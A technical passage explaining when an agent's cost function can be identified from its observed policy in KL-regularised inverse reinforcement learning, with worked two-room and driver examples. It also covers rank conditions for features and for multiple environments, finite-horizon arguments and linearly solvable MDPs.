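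Suppose the two rooms have a cellar behind a locked door. Adding 1,000 to every cost in the cellar would change nothing the observer could see, but it would matter a great deal if somebody unlocked the door. An agent does reveal its policy in states it rarely enters, such as when a driver runs out of fuel once in ten years, but an observer would need a very long record to estimate it. The costs of actions that the reference policy never takes can't be inferred from behaviour, just like the costs in the cellar.

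### What the policy does determine

For any policy m started in s₀, the expected discounted cost under c_v is v(s₀) plus the expected discounted cost under the log-ratio cost. The shaping term v(s₀) doesn't depend on m, so it cancels when we compare two policies that start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. All compatible costs therefore rank policies in the same order and agree on the difference in expected discounted cost between any two of them.

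For example, suppose two agents start in L, where one always heads for R and the other tosses a coin. If the cost is 1.54 per step in L, their total costs are 1.54 and 8.47. Under the log-ratio cost the totals are −4.70 and 2.23, and if staying is free they are −13.86 and −6.93. The difference is 6.93 in all three cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that comparing policies in an unchanged environment does not require recovering the true reward. An engineer choosing between two controllers for the same roads can score both with the log-ratio cost.

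However, the starting point has to be the same. The observed policy doesn't determine whether the agent would rather start in L or in R, because the answer differs among three costs that all fit the policy. If time in L has a cost, starting there is worse by 1.54. Under the log-ratio cost, the two rooms are equally good. If staying has no cost, L is better by 13.86.

All compatible costs also give the same predictions about some changed circumstances. The KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference but not on the cost, so the predicted behaviour at a different temperature or with a different reference policy is the same under all of them. For example, if β in the two rooms fell from 1 to 0.5, the odds of heading for R would rise to 16 to 1. The predictions also match if a known amount is added to the cost of an action, or if the action is banned, because a ban removes some policies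 from the ranking without reordering the rest. All these predictions match only if the transition law and the discount factor stay the same.

In any one state, the policy determines the difference in immediate cost between two actions only if both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose the petrol station has a near pump and a far pump, the reference policy uses them equally often, and the driver uses the near one twice as often as the far one. Both pumps fill the tank, so the choice doesn't affect what happens tomorrow. At a temperature of four minutes, using the far pump must therefore cost 4 log 2, or about 2.8 minutes, more than using the near one. This calculation doesn't work for stopping versus driving on, because those actions leave different amounts of fuel in the tank.

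If transitions are deterministic, we can also compare whole paths. Adding up the compatible cost along a path of T steps gives

Σₜ γᵗ c_v(sₜ,aₜ) = v(s₀) − γᵀ v(s_T) − β Σₜ γᵗ log( π(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ) ).

Two paths with the same start, the same end and the same length share the v terms, so the policy determines the difference in their costs. In the two rooms, an agent can get from L to R in two steps by staying and then moving, or by moving and then staying. Staying first costs 1.386 more under every compatible cost. If the paths differ in length, the final value is discounted differently in each, so the comparison again depends on v.

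The general rule uses the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. A policy's expected total is the sum of the costs weighted by its occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. The observer can work out a weighted sum of costs if its shaping terms cancel for every potential h. The weights for which they cancel are exactly the differences between two occupancy measures with the same starting distribution, up to a scale factor. So one observed policy determines the differences between the expected totals of policies with the same starting distribution, and anything that follows from those differences.

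### The log-ratio cost only copies

We can compute the log-ratio cost without knowing the transition law, and this convenience is also why it fails as a prediction.

An agent with this cost still has a soft value of zero in every state of any environment with the same states and actions, because the earlier calculation did not depend on where the actions lead or on the discount factor. Its optimal policy is therefore always π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call rewards of this kind myopic. Anyone who uses the log-ratio cost to predict how an agent will respond to a change in the dynamics or discount factor will predict that it keeps following π.

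Suppose the two actions in L are swapped, so that "stay" now takes the agent to R and "move" keeps it in L, while R is unchanged. An agent that dislikes being in L can still reach either room from either room, and its problem is the same as before with two labels exchanged. It chooses "stay" in L with probability 0.8, and so still goes to R with probability 0.8. The log-ratio cost was fitted when "move" led out of L, so "move" still has the lower cost. An agent with that cost would choose "move" with probability 0.8 and therefore remain in L with probability 0.8.

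Anyone who made this mistake while acting on the agent's behalf would raise its total cost. Suppose an assistant optimises the log-ratio cost, but the agent's true cost is 1.54 per step in L. Starting from L, the agent's total cost, including the KL cost, would be 11.3 instead of the 6.2 it could achieve by acting for itself.

The problem comes from the term γE[h(s')]. Under the original transition law, it cancelled the h term in the next step's cost. After the swap, the action keeps the same value of γE[h(s')] but leads to different states, so the two terms no longer cancel. The original shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on the state the agent actually reaches. An inferred cost depends only on the state and action, and its values have the old transition law built in.

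The log-ratio cost gives the right prediction for some agents, such as the driver who minds only the warning light, but not for the driver who fears being stranded. Observations under a second transition law can distinguish these drivers, but a longer record under the first law cannot.

### Choosing one cost from the set

An algorithm that returns a single cost must choose it from all those that fit the policy. In a 2021 simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues gave a standard optimiser the exact policy and transition law, so there was no sampling error. They ran it from six random starting points. It reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but did not recover the true reward. Later estimators face the same ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* obtains a unique answer only by adding an explicit condition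 on the reward.

The simplest rule is to set v to zero, which gives the log-ratio cost. Another is to take the smallest compatible cost. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* defines the *least-squares* reward as the compatible reward with the lowest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the agent visits it in the long run. This reward is unique, and the projection that produces it does not magnify errors in the estimated policy. But the weights depend on the agent's behaviour. Two agents with identical costs but different temperatures would visit the states in different proportions, so the rule could assign them different costs. The paper describes the result as a canonical representative and says that it does not remove the ambiguity.

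A third approach is to *normalise*, by fixing an average of the costs in each state. Choose a distribution μ over the actions and a target g(s), and require Σₐ μ(a|s)c(s,a) = g(s). If μ puts all its weight on one action, this sets the cost of that action. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the costs in each state sum to zero. Write ℓ(s,a) for the log-ratio cost. Substituting c_v into the condition gives

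v(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) ( g(s) − ℓ(s,a) + γE[v(s')] ).

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for the policy μ with immediate cost g − ℓ. It has one solution, so every normalisation of this kind determines exactly one compatible cost. In the two rooms, setting the cost of staying to zero gives v(L) = −0.916/0.1 = −9.16 and v(R) = 0.470/0.1 = 4.70. These values give the cost of 13.86.

Here are four compatible costs for the two rooms, with what each implies after the swap.

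| Cost | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move | Probability of heading from L to R after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in L | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Least-squares | 1.16 | 0.40 | −0.29 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Log-ratio | 0.92 | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.92 | 20% |
| Staying is free | 0 | −13.86 | 0 | 13.86 | practically 0% |

Under the last cost, leaving L originally reduced the agent's total cost by 13.86, and returning added the same amount back. After the swap, choosing "move" in L keeps the agent there, so it can reduce its total cost by 13.86 at every step. It would even accept an added cost to leave R and reach L. Other values of v could produce every probability in between, and higher ones.

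Kang calls fixing the payoff of one action "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This holds for behaviour in the observed environment, since every policy with full support still has a cost that fits. The claim fails when the transition law changes, because an agent with a nonzero cost for staying will not behave like one whose cost for staying is zero.

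All these rules are conventions, not discoveries about the agent. The choice of rule makes no difference when we compare policies in the same environment, so we can choose whichever is convenient. To predict behaviour under new transitions, or to say what the agent cares about, we need evidence from outside the observed policy to support the rule. For example, a health economist might know from historical records how patients fare on average under standard care, and set g to match. In that case g is a measurement, and the cost it picks out is only as accurate as the records.

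## Assumptions that single out one cost

One observed policy does not determine the soft value of any state, so different costs can fit it and lead to different predictions about a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the compatible costs give the same predictions for every transition law near the observed one, and for every limit on side costs, only if they are equal up to a constant.

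An analyst who cannot gather more observations can use assumptions to fill in the missing numbers. If an assumption restricts behaviour, the recorded behaviour can contradict it. Other assumptions are consistent with every possible record, so the analyst has to defend them on other grounds.

### Costs that depend only on the state

Suppose the agent minds where it is but not what it does there. The formula for compatible costs must then give the same number for every action in a state. Setting c_v(s,a) equal to c_v(s,b) for two actions a and b, v(s) cancels and leaves

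γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] ) = −β( log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) − log(π(b|s)/π0(b|s)) ).

If the cost depends only on the state, two actions in the same state cost the same now, so any preference between them relative to the reference must come from future costs. Each such comparison gives a linear equation in the unknown values, with a constant term known from the policy and the reference. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only cost fits the policy exactly when all these equations have a common solution.

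In the two rooms, the equation for moving rather than staying in L is

0.9( v(R) − v(L) ) = −log(0.8/0.2) = −1.386,

so v(L) − v(R) = 1.540. The equation for R gives the same number. Substituting it into the compatible costs gives c(L) − c(R) = 1.540 as well. Of all the costs in the earlier table, only the one on time spent in L is state-only, and every other state-only cost that fits differs from it by a constant. The two differences are equal because both rooms offer the same choice of next room, so being in L is worse only by the cost of the present step.

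The assumption fails if, for example, the agent heads for R with probability 0.8 from L but 0.9 from R. The equation for L still gives v(L) − v(R) = 1.540, but the equation for R gives (log 9)/0.9 = 2.441 for the same difference, so no state-only cost produces this policy.

The test is more demanding when there are more actions. With n states and k actions, there are n(k−1) equations and at most n − 1 unknown differences between values. This leaves one check in the two-room example and at least 31 with ten states and five actions. Frequencies estimated from a finite record will never satisfy the equations exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce.

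If it is, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the least-squares solution for v, which in a sense keeps the cost's dependence on actions as small as possible. For the 0.8 and 0.9 policy, that solution is v(L) − v(R) = 1.991. The resulting cost is 1.70 higher per step in L than in R, with 0.41 added for every move between rooms. This cost plausibly describes an agent that dislikes both L and moving, but an agent with no cost of moving would behave identically if its reference policy stayed put 60% of the time. A failed test means that at least one assumption is wrong, possibly the one about the reference policy.

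The test can reject the assumption but can't confirm it, because the log-ratio cost depends on the action and still produces the 0.8 policy, just as the cost on time in L does. For the driver, we can reject the assumption without a test, because the detour to the pump is a cost of an action. An analyst who ignored the detour would attribute the whole four-minute margin to the future and conclude that driving on makes it four minutes worse, when the true figure in the earlier example was 14.

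A state-only cost may not be unique even when one exists. Cao and colleagues show that it is unique up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, given the current state, does not depend on the action. For deterministic transitions, they restate this condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if some state leads to one of them under one action and to the other under another action. The cost is unique up to a constant exactly when every pair of states is joined by a chain of links.

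An agent that alternates between day states and night states shows how this fails. No state has both a day and a night as possible next states, so the agent never chooses between them. We could add ten to the cost of every day state without changing the agent's behaviour, because no action changes how many days there will be.

When transitions are random, links between states are enough to single out one cost if each state also has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Some such condition is necessary because an agent with only one action has the same policy under every cost, even if its next state is random and every state is linked to every other.

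Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the classifier-based method described earlier, relies on the state-only assumption. It splits the classifier's score into a reward for the state and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang finds that this resolves the ambiguity only when the reward is state-only, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered, and training reaches its exact optimum.

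### One known cost in each state

Economists usually allow costs to depend on actions and instead assume that they know the cost of one action in each state, called the *anchor*. This is the normalisation from the previous section with all the weight on one action, but now the anchored cost is meant to be true. Writing a_s for the anchor in state s, the compatible-cost formula becomes

v(s) = c(s,a_s) + β log( π(a_s|s)/π0(a_s|s) ) + γE[v(s')|s,a_s].

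As with any such normalisation, this equation has exactly one solution for v, and the inversion formula then gives every other cost. Kang credits the argument to Magnac and Thesmar.

In the two rooms, suppose we know that staying costs 1.54 in L and nothing in R. Solving the equation in each room gives v(L) = 6.24 and v(R) = 4.70, and both moves then cost the same as staying. If we assume instead that staying costs nothing in either room, we get the cost of −13.86 for leaving L. An error of the same size in every anchor only adds a constant to all costs, so we only need to know how the anchor's cost differs between states.

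The choice of anchor also affects how much an error in the assumed cost changes the inferred costs. If the assumed cost of staying in L is too high by 0.1, the inferred cost of moving out of L is too high by 1.0, because the equation treats staying as something the agent could do forever. If moving is the anchor instead and its assumed cost in L is too high by 0.1, the inferred costs of staying are off by about 0.05.

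Kang gives the example of John Rust's model of bus maintenance. The state is the engine's mileage, the actions are to keep the engine or replace it, and replacement is the anchor. This is a good choice if a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one, because the differences between states are then known to be zero. Replacement also resets the mileage, so the expected future after it is the same from every state, and the equation reduces to

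v(s) = constant + β log( π(replace|s)/π0(replace|s) ).

Suppose the reference probability of replacement is the same at every mileage, and a manager replaces 2% of engines at one mileage and 10% at a higher one. The higher-mileage state is then worse by β log 5, or about 1.6β. We can calculate this from the frequencies without solving for the values of the other states.

An analyst cannot test an anchor with any record of behaviour, because some cost is compatible with the behaviour whatever value the analyst gives the anchor. Evidence for the anchor has to come from another source, such as an invoice for an engine.

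### Costs built from known features

A third approach is to assume the cost is a weighted sum of d known features, such as minutes of detour and minutes at the roadside, with unknown weights. Two sets of weights can both fit the policy only if the costs they produce differ by a shaping term. The analyst therefore has to check whether any combination of features is a shaping term.

Linear algebra answers this. Let F be a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each feature. Let G have the same rows and a column for each state, which holds the shaping term for a potential of one in that state and zero elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that exactly one cost of the assumed form fits if

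rank [F G] = rank F + rank G.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. If the rank of the combined matrix equals the sum of the separate ranks, no nonzero cost built from the features is also a shaping term. The analyst can check this condition before observing any behaviour, because it involves only the features, the transition law and the discount factor. The features must also be linearly independent if the analyst wants to determine the weights as well as the cost. For agents with limits on side costs, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour append the side costs to G as extra columns.

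A constant cost is also a shaping term, so the condition fails if the features can add up to a constant. This failure is harmless if constants are the only shaping terms the features can produce. State-only costs with one feature for each state are an example.

Suppose we describe the two-room agent by its time in L and its number of moves. Both F and G have rank two, and together they have rank four, so the condition holds. The 0.8 policy gives a weight of 1.54 on time in L and zero on moves. The policy that failed the state-only test gives weights of 1.70 and 0.41, the same cost as least squares gave.

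Replacing the number of moves with a feature that counts +1 for leaving L and −1 for returning reduces the combined rank to three. A cost of 1.54 for each step in L fits the 0.8 policy, but so does a cost of −13.86 on the new feature with no weight on time in L. The new feature looks reasonable, since it could represent a toll charged in one direction and refunded in the other, but no amount of data from this environment would distinguish the two explanations.

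Nearly failing the test is almost as bad in practice. The signed count of crossings passes when it is the only feature, but it gets closer to a shaping term as γ approaches one, so small errors in the estimated policy produce large errors in the weight. Cao and colleagues make the same point about linear systems of this kind in general and recommend checking how well conditioned they are.

The rank condition also does not show that the features are the right ones. With few features and many state-action pairs, most policies do not fit any choice of weights, so the analyst can reject the model if the observed policy is one of them. But if there are as many features as independent numbers in the policy, as with two features in the two rooms, every policy fits some choice of weights once the rank condition holds. If the analyst has left out something the agent cares about, its effect will then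 be attributed to the other features, and the fit will not reveal the omission.

### A deadline, with costs that stay the same

An agent with a deadline changes its behaviour as the deadline approaches because it has less time left. If its costs do not change, comparing its early and late behaviour can separate immediate costs from later ones.

If the two-room agent has a fixed number of steps and incurs no cost after the last one, three of the costs from the previous section predict the following probabilities of heading for R.

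| Cost | Every step before the last | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in L | 80% | 50% |
| Log-ratio | 80% | 80% |
| Staying is free | 80% | practically 100% |

On the last step, an agent penalised only for time spent in L gains nothing by changing where it goes next, so it follows the reference policy. An agent with the log-ratio cost is still penalised for heading to L. The observer can therefore use the last decision to distinguish three costs that even a longer record without a deadline could not distinguish. But each episode has only one last step, so the observer needs many separate episodes.

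In general, the last step determines the cost up to one number per state, because c(s,a) = u(s) − β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), where π is the policy on that step and u(s) is the soft value with one step left. The step before it then gives equations for u:

γ( E[u(s')|s,a] − E[u(s')|s,b] ) = −β × (log-odds of a over b on the next-to-last step, minus the log-odds on the last step).

These have the same form as the equations for state-only costs, except that the change in the log-odds replaces the log-odds. Earlier steps give more equations, and the equations can be inconsistent, so we can test the assumption that the cost does not change.

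Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions for determining the cost, up to a constant, when the agent always starts in the same state. The agent must be able to be in any state at the time of its last decision, and the available action sequences must differ enough in where they take it. The test for the second condition uses the expected discounted time the agent spends in each of the n states, which gives a list of n numbers for every action sequence. If n of these lists are linearly independent, the cost is determined up to a constant. If the agent can reach every state in time but there are fewer than n independent lists, it is not.

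For deterministic transitions, they also bound how long the task has to be. If the agent can stay put in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, then d + 1 decisions are enough. In the two rooms, that is two decisions. If the agent can't stay put, two round trips whose lengths have no common factor are sufficient instead. In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The round trips from A take two and three steps, and seven decisions are enough.

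Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a closely related result for deterministic problems. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, behaviour always determines how the total costs of complete trajectories compare. Recovering the cost of each state-action pair from these totals is harder and requires a sufficiently varied set of trajectories.

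A graph can represent the problem, with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If the agent can get from any point to any other, the costs are identifiable for some horizon exactly when the lengths of all round trips have no common factor greater than one. If some starting point can reach every point in exactly T₀ steps, a horizon of 2T₀ is enough. An algorithm can check the common-factor condition in time proportional to the number of arrows.

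The agent that alternates between days and nights fails this test, because all its round trips have even length. Cao and colleagues give the general counterexample: if every path cycles through a fixed sequence of groups of states, one can add b to the costs in one group and subtract b/γ from those in the next. However long the horizon, the two changes cancel along every path, apart from a remainder at the start or the deadline that the agent's actions cannot affect.

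The pattern breaks if the agent can stay put in even one state, because staying put is a round trip of length one. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

Random transitions can make the method fail entirely. In another example by Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so the agent behaves the same way whether all states are equally good or one is much better than the rest. In Cao and colleagues' terms, every action sequence gives the same list of expected times.

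The method also depends on knowing what happens at the deadline. If an agent faces a cost for time spent in L and an extra cost of 1.54 for ending there, it will head for R with 80% probability at every step, including the last. An observer who assumes that nothing follows the deadline will infer the log-ratio cost from this behaviour and will be unable to detect the mistake from the record.

If the cost may change at every step, each step has its own free value function and the ambiguity is larger than before. In *Learning true objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to characterise several notions of identifiability on finite horizons. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) instead look for the simplest explanation, such as the costs that change the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards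 from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single cost can explain it. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. This works because a shaping term that is the same on every step can absorb any difference in the final values, so whether one cost fits a period does not depend on what comes after it.

One can also assume that the cost is built from a small number of *unknown* features. Finding the smallest number is a hard problem, but convex optimisation can approximate it. In both cases, the preference for simplicity comes from the analyst. It is reasonable for a worker whose priorities change once a year, but less so for one whose mood changes daily.

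### Agents that choose their next state

In one class of problems, costs are easy to infer because the model leaves so little to find. In a *linearly solvable* problem, the agent has no separate list of actions. It chooses the probabilities u(s'|s) of the next state directly. If it does nothing, the state changes according to the *passive dynamics* p(s'|s). The agent pays a cost q(s) for being in a state, plus the KL divergence of u from p. Take β = 1, and suppose that the task ends when the agent reaches a goal and that there is no discounting. Then

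v(s) = q(s) + min over u of Σ u(s'|s) ( log( u(s'|s)/p(s'|s) ) + v(s') ).

The minimisation is the single-decision problem from earlier, with next states as the options, p as the reference and v(s') as the cost of each option. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, defines the *desirability* of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). The solution is then

u*(s'|s) = p(s'|s) z(s') / Σ p(s''|s) z(s''), where the sum is over all next states s''.

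The agent takes the passive dynamics and shifts probability towards desirable states. Substituting the minimum back gives v(s) = q(s) − log Σ p(s'|s) z(s'), and taking exponentials gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s'|s) z(s').

This is the linear Bellman equation. Given the costs at the goal, a standard linear solver finds z in one pass, whereas an ordinary soft Bellman equation requires repeated approximation. If the task goes on forever and the agent minimises its average cost, the equation becomes an eigenvalue problem. With discounting, the equation is no longer linear.

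To infer the cost, rearrange the same equation:

q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')).

We still need v, but we can now infer it from behaviour. If the agent can go from s to either of two states, dividing u*/p for the first by u*/p for the second gives the ratio of their desirabilities, and so the difference between their values. The unknown cost is one number per state instead of one per state and action, so the policy contains enough information to determine it.

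*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) describes the cost and value functions as uniquely defined by the policy. This follows from assuming that the cost depends only on the state. A linearly solvable problem is the same as a KL-regularised problem in which the actions are the next states, every action succeeds and only the state has a cost. The condition on linked states therefore applies here too, and the costs of an agent that alternates between days and nights remain ambiguous. If we let the cost q depend on the next state as well, we get back the full ambiguity due to shaping.

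Dvijotham and Todorov used this structure to build an algorithm called OptV. It starts from a record of transitions and known passive dynamics. Let A(s) be the number of recorded arrivals in a state and B(s) the number of departures. Apart from a term that does not involve v, the negative log-likelihood of the record is

Σ A(s) v(s) + Σ B(s) log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')).

This function is convex in v, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At the minimum, the predicted number of arrivals in each state matches the observed number. OptV minimises the function to find v, then computes the cost once from the formula for q.

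The order affects speed because a variant called OptQ, which searches over the costs directly, has to solve the agent's whole decision problem at every step to find the behaviour each candidate cost predicts. Dvijotham and Todorov show that the maximum entropy method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues is a special case of OptQ with uniform passive dynamics.

A 2010 test of OptV used grid worlds with obstacles. The behaviour came from an ordinary agent with one action for each neighbouring cell. Each action succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to one of the other neighbours. OptV received the agent's exact visiting frequencies, so there was no sampling error. It recovered a value function very close to the true one. OptQ and the maximum entropy method produced the same result but took about 20 times as long. OptV's inferred policy had an expected cost 6% above the optimum on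 the grid of size 9 and 0.3% above on the grid of size 40.

Inferring costs from finite data was harder. In a test with a swinging pendulum and 12,000 recorded transitions, OptV did poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state. It did much better when it fitted a few smooth functions and adjusted their shapes to the data. More recent methods, including the 2025 approach based on classification and regression, avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly without requiring the agent to choose its own transitions.

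The obvious objection to linearly solvable models is that real agents can't choose their transitions freely. Suppose a driver who continues with a low tank has a 10% chance of running dry and losing 90 minutes. A real driver who continues faces an expected loss of nine minutes. If continuing is the passive dynamics and β is four minutes, a linearly solvable driver could remove the risk for a KL cost of 4 log(1/0.9), or 0.42 minutes. An observer who used this model would misjudge how much the real driver minds running dry.

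Dvijotham and Todorov anticipate this criticism, and one of their two replies is that the formulation is newer than the traditional one but no less natural, since people often use traditional models for physical systems that have continuous actions and move on their own. This reply works well for some machines. When a motor pushes a mechanical system and random disturbances act through the same channels as the motor, the KL cost becomes the familiar quadratic cost of effort as the time steps shrink. But the reply doesn't help with the driver, who has no control that continuously adjusts the chance of running out of fuel.

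Dvijotham and Todorov also reply that a linearly solvable problem can approximate a traditional one. In each state, the analyst chooses passive dynamics and a state cost so that imitating any real action has the same cost as taking it. The approximate agent can also choose probabilities that no real action produces, which introduces errors. They compare this to relaxing an integer problem into a continuous one, which doesn't guarantee the same answer but often gives a close one much faster. To use the approximation for inference, they assume that the costs of actions are known and that the number of actions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

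The grid-world results support this reply, but the grid world is an easy case, because an agent that can aim at any neighbouring cell and reach it nine times out of ten comes close to choosing its next state. Todorov reports a similarly good match for a machine-repair problem, where the approximate policy cost 1% more than the best one and random choices cost 64% more. We can't tell from these figures how large the errors become when the important outcomes are mostly luck, as they are for the driver.

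## Observing the same agent in several environments

An observer who distrusts assumptions about the cost can instead observe the agent under different conditions. If the transition law or the discount factor changes while the cost stays the same, the new policy provides new information about the cost, because the change alters the value of future states but not the immediate cost.

### Two policies, one cost

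Write subscripts 1 and 2 for the two environments. Each policy has its own set of compatible costs, and the true cost belongs to both sets. Setting the two formulas for it equal gives

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] = β log( π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s) ).

The reference policy cancels if it is the same in both environments. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side, so this is a system of linear equations in the two value functions, with one equation for each state and action.

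Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. In other words, no shaping term works in both environments, apart from a constant. They prove that for such a pair, either no cost fits both policies or the cost is identifiable up to a constant. The proof is short. Two solutions of the linear system differ by a solution of the equation above, so v₁ is known up to a constant, and the inversion formula then gives the cost.

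In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this definition, which is awkward to check directly, into a rank test. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2n columns, where n is the number of states. The first n columns hold the coefficients of v₁, and the last n hold those of v₂. The cost is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the cost always changes both value functions without changing either policy.

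In the two rooms, let the second environment be the one with the actions swapped in L, and suppose the observer sees the agent choose "stay" there 80% of the time. In R it still stays 80% of the time. With x and y for the values of L and R, the equations are

L, stay: 0.1x₁ + 0.916 = x₂ − 0.9y₂ − 0.470

L, move: x₁ − 0.9y₁ − 0.470 = 0.1x₂ + 0.916

R, stay: 0.1y₁ − 0.470 = 0.1y₂ − 0.470

R, move: y₁ − 0.9x₁ + 0.916 = y₂ − 0.9x₂ + 0.916.

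The third equation gives y₁ = y₂, and the fourth then gives x₁ = x₂. Either of the others gives 0.9(x₁ − y₁) = 1.386, so x₁ − y₁ = 1.540. The rank is three, so only a constant remains free. Substituting these results back shows that each action in L costs 1.540 more than either action in R. The state-only assumption produced the same cost, but here the observer inferred from the data that the two actions in a room cost the same, rather than assuming it.

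If the agent had kept choosing "move" in L 80% of the time after the swap, all four right-hand sides would have been zero, and the solution would have been the log-ratio cost. Such an agent cares which action it takes but not where the action leads.

A single policy is always consistent with the model, but two policies together may not be. Suppose that after the swap the agent stays or moves with equal probability in L but behaves as before in R. The equations for R again give x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂. The equation for staying in L then gives a difference of 1.018 between the rooms, but the equation for moving gives 0.522. No cost explains both policies, so the agent's cost, temperature or reference must have changed, or the model is wrong. With n states and k actions there are nk − 2n + 1 such checks, as many as in the state-only test.

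Changing the discount factor can distinguish between candidate costs, just as changing the transition law can. In the original two rooms, three costs that fit the first policy equally well at γ = 0.9 predict different behaviour at γ = 0.5.

| Cost | Heads for R, γ = 0.9 | Heads for R, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in L | 80% | 68% |
| Log-ratio | 80% | 80% |
| Staying is free | 80% | 99.9% |

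The agent that dislikes L goes to R because of the next step, so it makes less effort when the next step counts for less. In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested the use of two discount factors on the simulated problem with ten states and five actions, where the reward could not be recovered from a single policy. Given exact policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, the optimiser recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with some numerical error. They also show that two discount factors are always enough in one-dimensional problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

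Rolland and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, changing only the discount factor identifies the cost if and only if the transition law would identify a state-only cost from one policy. The agent that alternates between days and nights fails this condition, so observing a more patient version of it would not identify its cost.

All of this requires c(s,a) to stay the same when the environment changes, which may not hold. If the agent incurs a cost for passing through the doorway, that cost depends on the outcome of the action. In L, "move" incurs the cost before the swap and "stay" incurs it afterwards. An observer who treats it as a cost of choosing "move" will be solving for a number that has changed between the two observations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that costs which depend on the next state add further ambiguities, and that their results on transfer would need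 a new proof to cover such costs.

### More agents, and variables nobody controls

The rank test extends to any number of environments. With three, the observer sets the first formula for the cost equal to the second and to the third, and needs a rank of 3n − 1. The observations could come from several experts who share a cost or, as Rolland and colleagues suggest, from one expert whose circumstances change over time. A single expert is more plausible in most applications, because two investors, for example, may well want different things.

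Experiments from 2022 that used exact policies suggest that arbitrary pairs of environments usually meet the rank condition. All 100 randomly generated pairs, with 18 states and five actions, had the required rank of 35. A pair of 100-cell grids also met the condition, although they differed only in how often a random step replaced the chosen one (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

Random matrices make identification look easier than it often is, though, because every action in them affects everything. Real problems often contain an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather or the state of the market, which the agent cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that the cost is then not identifiable up to a constant from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. Any cost that depends only on the weather is a shaping term, whose potential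 is the expected discounted total of that cost from today's weather onwards. The agent therefore behaves the same way whether it likes or dislikes rain.

This gap is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the weather. In experiments on a 400-state grid with random wind, the cost was never identified, and observing a fifth expert added nothing after four experts with different winds. Yet the cost inferred from those four gave the right policy under a new wind distribution.

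Restricting the cost to a combination of known features can make it recoverable when the unrestricted test fails. Rolland and colleagues add columns for d features to the test matrix, which must then have rank 2n + d, or one less if the features can add up to a constant. They apply this to a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates exogenously. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the unrestricted test gives a rank of 552, but 799 is needed. With three features (sales, the capital left after depreciation and new investment), the rank is the required 803, and the procedure recovers the weights exactly. This works because no combination of the features depends on productivity alone.

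### When the environments are nearly the same

A rank is a whole number, and it jumps as soon as two environments differ at all. In the two rooms, the swap can be replaced with a much smaller change, in which each action in L has a probability p of doing what the other action normally does, with p = 1 giving the full swap. The rank is three for every p above zero, so the cost is identifiable in theory.

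Taking differences between the two actions in each room reduces the equations to

v₁(L) − v₁(R) = ( κ₁ − κ₂ + (1 − 2p)(ρ₂ − ρ₁) ) / (1.8p),

where κ is the log-odds of moving in L and ρ is the log-odds of staying in R. For the full swap, the numerator is 2.77 and the denominator 1.8. At p = 0.01 they are 0.028 and 0.018. The answer is 1.54 in both cases, but now suppose the observer misjudges the first policy slightly and records 79% instead of 80% for moving in L. With the full swap the answer drops to 1.51. With p = 0.01 it drops to −1.87, and the observer concludes that the agent is better off in L.

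Cao and colleagues recommend checking the matrix's conditioning with its *singular values*, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant, so they divide the largest by the second smallest. A high ratio means that the system magnifies errors. The ratio is about 12 for the full swap and about 240 at p = 0.01.

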